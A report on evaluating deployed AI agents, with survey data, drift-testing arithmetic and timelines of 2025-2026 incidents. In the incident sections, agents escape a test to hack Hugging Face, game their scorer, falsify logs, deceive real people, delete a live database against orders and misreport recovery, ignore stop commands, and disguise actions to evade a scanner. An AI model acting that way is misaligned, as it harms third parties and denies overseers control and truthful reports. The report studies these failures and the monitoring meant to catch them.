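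Of the 60 people who answered the question, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Even if the sample were random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The limit is often part of the design. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance, and some agents could only suggest actions for an engineer to carry out. A low number of steps therefore doesn't show that people step in because they notice errors.

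Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, and they could choose several methods. People checked results in 74% of these systems, model judges in 52% and fixed rules in 42%. These answers don't show which method was primary, so they don't support the abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Most teams that used a model judge also had people check results. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

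In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions, so most would have little record to consult if they later had to explain one. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy agents received, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. A firm with several bookkeepers can therefore expect each to supervise the same assistant quite differently.

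Self-reports can't establish what people do. A developer can't report a harmful action they approved without noticing, and "often" may mean daily to one person and weekly to another. Someone who says they don't log actions may be using a harness that logs them automatically. Direct records avoid these problems but don't show whether a silent user was watching.

Volunteer samples are also hard to generalize from, because nobody knows how the people who didn't take part would have answered. Pan and colleagues interviewed only teams that had brought an agent at least to the pilot stage and were willing to discuss it, and they acknowledge that their survey probably leans towards people in their own professional networks. Wu and colleagues offered $6 per valid response and kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 for finishing too quickly, and five submissions came from self-identified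 bots or language models. This screening was necessary, but the remaining developers may still be unrepresentative.

The SWE-chat figures also changed as the sample grew. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier result from 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the users' commits (saved versions of a project), compared with 59% in the current data. Agents may have improved, but the set of volunteers also changed. The data may also be missing sessions that users gave up on. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and had all failed, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

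### Watching one deployed agent for drift

The invoice firm can't learn from these studies whether its own assistant has changed. To find out, it can save 100 tasks with known answers and a copy of the memory store before release. Each month, it copies the current store into a sandbox and runs the tasks against that copy. It also runs them with a fresh agent, which has the same model and tools but the memory from release day. With an empty memory, the fresh agent would fail because it would lack the approval rule and the suppliers' details. Afterwards the firm deletes the sandbox copy so that the live assistant doesn't learn from the test.

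When the bookkeeper properly changes a rule, such as the approval limit, someone has to update both the answers and the fresh agent's memory.

Suppose the fresh agent gets 90 tasks right and the one with the current memory gets 86. Both attempted the same tasks, so the firm can compare their results task by task. The agent with memory failed eight tasks that the fresh agent got right, and got four right that the fresh agent failed. If memory made no difference, each of these 12 differences would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least eight going against the agent with memory would then be 19%, so the fall could easily be chance.

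Two months later, the fresh agent again gets 90 right, but the one with the current memory gets only 76. This time 18 tasks went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of at least 18 out of 22 going the wrong way would be about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 18 failures may still have a single cause, such as one deleted rule.

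A firm that checks every month, and investigates whenever a result had less than a 5% chance of occurring without a real change, has up to a 46% probability of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Before changing anything, it should repeat the test with several runs per task.

To find the source of a fall, the firm can change one part at a time. These results are invented:

| Model | Tools | Memory | Tasks right |
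|---|---|---|---|
| From release | Replies recorded at release | From release | 91 |
| Current | Current | From release | 90 |
| Current | Current | Copy of current | 76 |
| From release | Current | Copy of current | 77 |
| Current | Replies recorded at release | Copy of current | 75 |

Only the memory makes a large difference here. If the figure in the second row had also fallen to 76, the firm would have suspected the model or the tools. The comparison requires access to the old model, which its provider may have withdrawn. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed already ran older models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent's workflows.

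Changes in users don't show up directly in these tests, because the tasks stay the same. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of domestic invoices correctly and 70% of foreign ones. If the foreign share grows from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate falls from 92.5% to 85%, although it handles each kind as well as before. The firm can detect this by comparing live results for each kind of invoice separately. Users can still affect results on the fixed tasks indirectly, by changing what the assistant remembers.

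### Releasing in stages when outcomes come late

Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to employees first, because errors there did less damage and experts were nearby to catch them. Others gave their agents read-only access, or kept the agents' changes in a sandbox until those changes passed a set of checks.

The invoice firm could begin by having the assistant prepare payments that the bookkeeper makes herself. The assistant could then pay invoices below €500 from known suppliers, and later those up to €5,000. To find out whether the assistant does better than the old procedure, the firm could assign small invoices to one or the other at random. If staff chose which invoices to give the assistant, they would probably choose the easy ones.

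The length of each stage should depend on how long it takes to notice errors. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns of its mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. A supplier may likewise take weeks to notice that a payment hasn't arrived.

Suppose the assistant makes 200 payments a week, 1% of them go to the wrong account, and suppliers always take six weeks to complain. After four weeks, the firm has made 800 payments and received no complaints, although eight payments went to the wrong account. If it moves to the next stage then, it does so without evidence that the payments were correct.

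Suppose a firm uses an agent to make payments and learns of each error through a complaint that arrives six weeks later. After ten weeks, the agent has made 2,000 payments and the firm knows of eight errors. Dividing eight by 2,000 gives an error rate of 0.4%, which is too low because payments from the last six weeks haven't had time to produce complaints. Dividing by only the 800 payments that are at least six weeks old gives the correct rate of 1%. In practice, complaints arrive at varying times, so the firm would have to learn from past errors how long to wait.

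The firm can get faster answers by checking a random sample, for instance by phoning the suppliers behind 20 payments each week. Two of the interviewed teams similarly sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and also sampled some with high scores, which can reveal errors that the scoring model misses. A sample of 20 will usually contain no wrong payment when the true rate is 1%, so the firm still has to combine several weeks of samples.

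Early signals can mislead if they measure something other than the outcome. Users in SWE-chat kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all of a commit, but 56% when they wrote code alongside it. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could be due to better code or less scrutiny. An automatic scan found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the commits that agents wrote almost alone, so less scrutiny is a real possibility. A low rate of corrections by the invoice firm's bookkeeper would be just as ambiguous.

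Waiting for outcomes also makes the evidence older. By the time the firm knows how the week-four payments turned out, the assistant has six more weeks of memory and may handle the same invoice differently. The firm can rerun the fixed tasks just before each new stage to test the assistant with the memory it will have when that stage starts.

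## Incident reports: what followed from an agent's actions

Incident reports start from a harm or a near miss and work backwards, often across several organisations. They are easier to compare when each case follows the same timeline: the action, its first outside effect, detection, containment, notice to the people affected, and repair.

Three cases from mid-2026 have dated records. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

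Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, AISI's *Incident Report*, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 18 June | 8 July, agents reach the internet | From 25 July |
| First outside effect | 18 June, agent reads non-public files | 11 July, agents enter live systems | 25–28 July, agents try to deceive real people |
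| Detection | By 12 August, at OpenAI | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | 28 July |
| Containment | From 14 September, agency works on the flaw | 13 July, Hugging Face cuts access; 20 July, OpenAI begins containment | 28 July, within an hour of the alert |
| Notice | 10 September | 20 July | By 5 August |
| Repair | Fixes to the portal | Rebuilt machines, new credentials | GitHub and AISI remove what the agents left behind |

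### Commands that didn't stop the agent

The evidence for two other well-known cases comes mainly from the users' own posts. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. According to Lemkin, the agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's ordinary rollback function recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

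The missing intervention point was a permission rule, since only an instruction protected the live data from the agent. The rollback repaired most of the damage, but Lemkin might not have tried it if he had believed the agent. A user should therefore check in the system itself whether an action can be undone.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source harness OpenClaw to go through her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting emails and kept going after she sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that compaction removed her instruction. Her explanation is consistent with the inbox experiment described earlier, but only the trace could confirm it.

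A stop command in the chat is just text to the model, which may not read it until the current batch of actions is over. Ending the program doesn't depend on the model. The invoice firm can test this in a sandbox by sending a stop command during a batch of payments and counting how many still go out. At one payment every two seconds, a one-minute delay means 30 more payments.

Stopping many agents takes longer than stopping one. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible. It then found another copy in use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop evaluations by agent, task or type of work.

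### An alert two weeks before the attack

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. After finding the next day that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, staff took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route.

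OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the message board existed or understand its significance. Outside readers judged this harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

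The decision of 27 June may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. To judge it fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But pausing a test does little harm and is easy to reverse, so even a fairly small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

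OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is weak evidence that the repair works, because the company improved the monitoring after studying this attack. It also doesn't cover how staff would have responded, and the June alert did not prevent the break-in even though it came two weeks earlier.

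### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that commercial AI models were little help in this because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead.

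The logs showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials.

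Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered most of the harm. Agents ran commands on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and change its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. The agents also used accounts belonging to people who had accidentally exposed their credentials online.

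### What an outside investigation added

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

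The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked so they could fool it. METR's account seems more convincing, because the agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. But they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking.

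Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Similarly, faulty instructions in AISI's tests led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But other agents in those tests went beyond their limits even though they had what they needed.

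The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that they succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but only in places and on a small scale. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and its role wasn't to verify it. Investigators should prefer logs that the agent can't write to, such as Hugging Face's records of the same actions.

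The transcripts were also so long that METR's investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR studied the agents in the test but not OpenAI's response, so the account of why the test continued on 27 June comes only from OpenAI.

### Eighty-four days and one hour

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs it, on 10 September. That is 12 days in June, 31 in July, 31 in August and 10 in September, or 84 days. (The first date is American and the second Australian. On a single clock, the delay was about 83 days.)

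OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs, so the company knew about it for at least the last 29 of the 84 days. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

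The agency also lost time, as OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and they opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Australia's own systems had detected nothing in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

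OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Even if it read none, the late notice kept the agency from repairing the flaw. The flaw was still there in September, so for at least 29 days OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system that nobody had told the agency about.

AISI reports that it contained its incident within about an hour, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 84 days. AISI's hour runs from the alert to the end of the test, whereas the 84 days run from the agent's action to the notice. The actions in AISI's tests had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI told GitHub, the software platform that the agents had used, before it published its report, which was online by 5 August, when Willison (2026) linked to it. The same intervals for all three cases look like this:

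| Interval | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside effect to discovery by the organisation running the agents | Up to 55 days | 8 days | Up to 3 days |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 1 day | At most 8 days |
| Total | 84 days | 9 days | At most 11 days |

AISI was still much faster, mainly because an alert went off while the agents were running. This was partly luck, because the alert came from general monitoring for unusual traffic, and AISI wasn't monitoring the agents' actions in real time. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access, and it admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

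In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. The interventions that worked came from outsiders who had never agreed to take part in the test. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

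### Pausing a model and watching whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company changed its oversight after an agent misbehaved. Staff had limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one run, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access.

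In another run, a scanner blocked the model, which then disguised its actions so that the scanner no longer detected them. Each step could pass a check that examined one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. If the model's actions seem to be heading past a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI restored limited access after making these changes.

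The evidence that this worked is thin. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but gives no numbers. It had developed new tests from observed failures of this kind, so the replay shows little about failures it had not yet seen. A replay could also pass without an unwanted action by chance.

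OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity, but one looks more like a near miss than a minor fault. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

The company also observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't report the number of sessions, so we can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate. It mentions tuning the monitor to interrupt less often, but gives no false positive rate. A better test would run the old and new safeguards on the same fresh tasks, with some planted violations, and count misses and false alarms.

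Even a good monitor protects only the work it covers. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The company had focused its monitoring on staff using agents for coding, and had run the hacking tests without that monitoring.

### How to trace the effects of an action

To find out what an agent's action led to, an evaluator can first list every system and person the action could have reached. The agent's own log is only a starting point for this list. For the Hugging Face attack, the list would include the owners of private datasets and of the exposed credentials, the other services whose accounts the agents used, and any later agent that could read what those agents left behind. The evaluator then asks each of them to check their own records, since some will have noticed nothing.

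The next step, preferably taken before looking at any results, is to set an observation period long enough for the slowest likely effect to appear. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted to GitHub, but other participants had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cite that post, including one by a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who stopped observing when OpenAI withdrew the post would have recorded no lasting effect.

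What agents leave behind can also extend the observation period. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Such leftovers work like an unplanned memory store, and they remain after a tester resets the agent. Observation should therefore continue until someone has confirmed that they are gone.

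Finally, the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the action. Suppose the invoice assistant mixes up the account numbers of 100 suppliers. Their late deliveries rise from 5 in the month before to 14 in the month after. For 100 similar suppliers whose numbers stayed correct, late deliveries rise from 5 to 9, perhaps because of a holiday. The increase is 9 in the first group and 4 in the second, so the mix-up caused an estimated 5 of the 14 late deliveries. This assumes that late deliveries would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the mix-up, and with numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance.

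A single event often has no comparison group. The six record entries show that people used the model's method, but not how much it improved their results. An evaluator could estimate the improvement by rerunning each entry without the method. The entries also don't show whether someone else would soon have found the method, and there is no similar test for that. For near misses, the evaluator has to ask what would have happened if the volunteer had accepted the malicious code.

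### What incident reports leave out

Most incident reports omit how many similar runs ended without trouble, so readers can't calculate a rate. AISI did report its total, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off some of the models' safeguards, and it warns that the results don't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

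Disclosure is also selective. The Medicare case came to light because the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search its old records. A company that keeps fewer logs, or never searches them, will have fewer incidents to report. Lemkin and Yue both had large online audiences, and someone without an audience who lost the same data might never have made the news.

Early incident reports also change. Dubach notes that OpenAI later added details about accounts on outside services, and that an edit to one of the published reports softened a claim about answer keys. He doesn't count this as a failure as long as the corrections are dated so readers can see what each organisation knew and when.

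The authors have interests too. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure and had reason to emphasise the repairs. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

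According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that would also examine which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address those causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation. Publishing the basic facts early would have helped Services Australia in August, when a two-line warning would have been enough for it to start work on the flaw.
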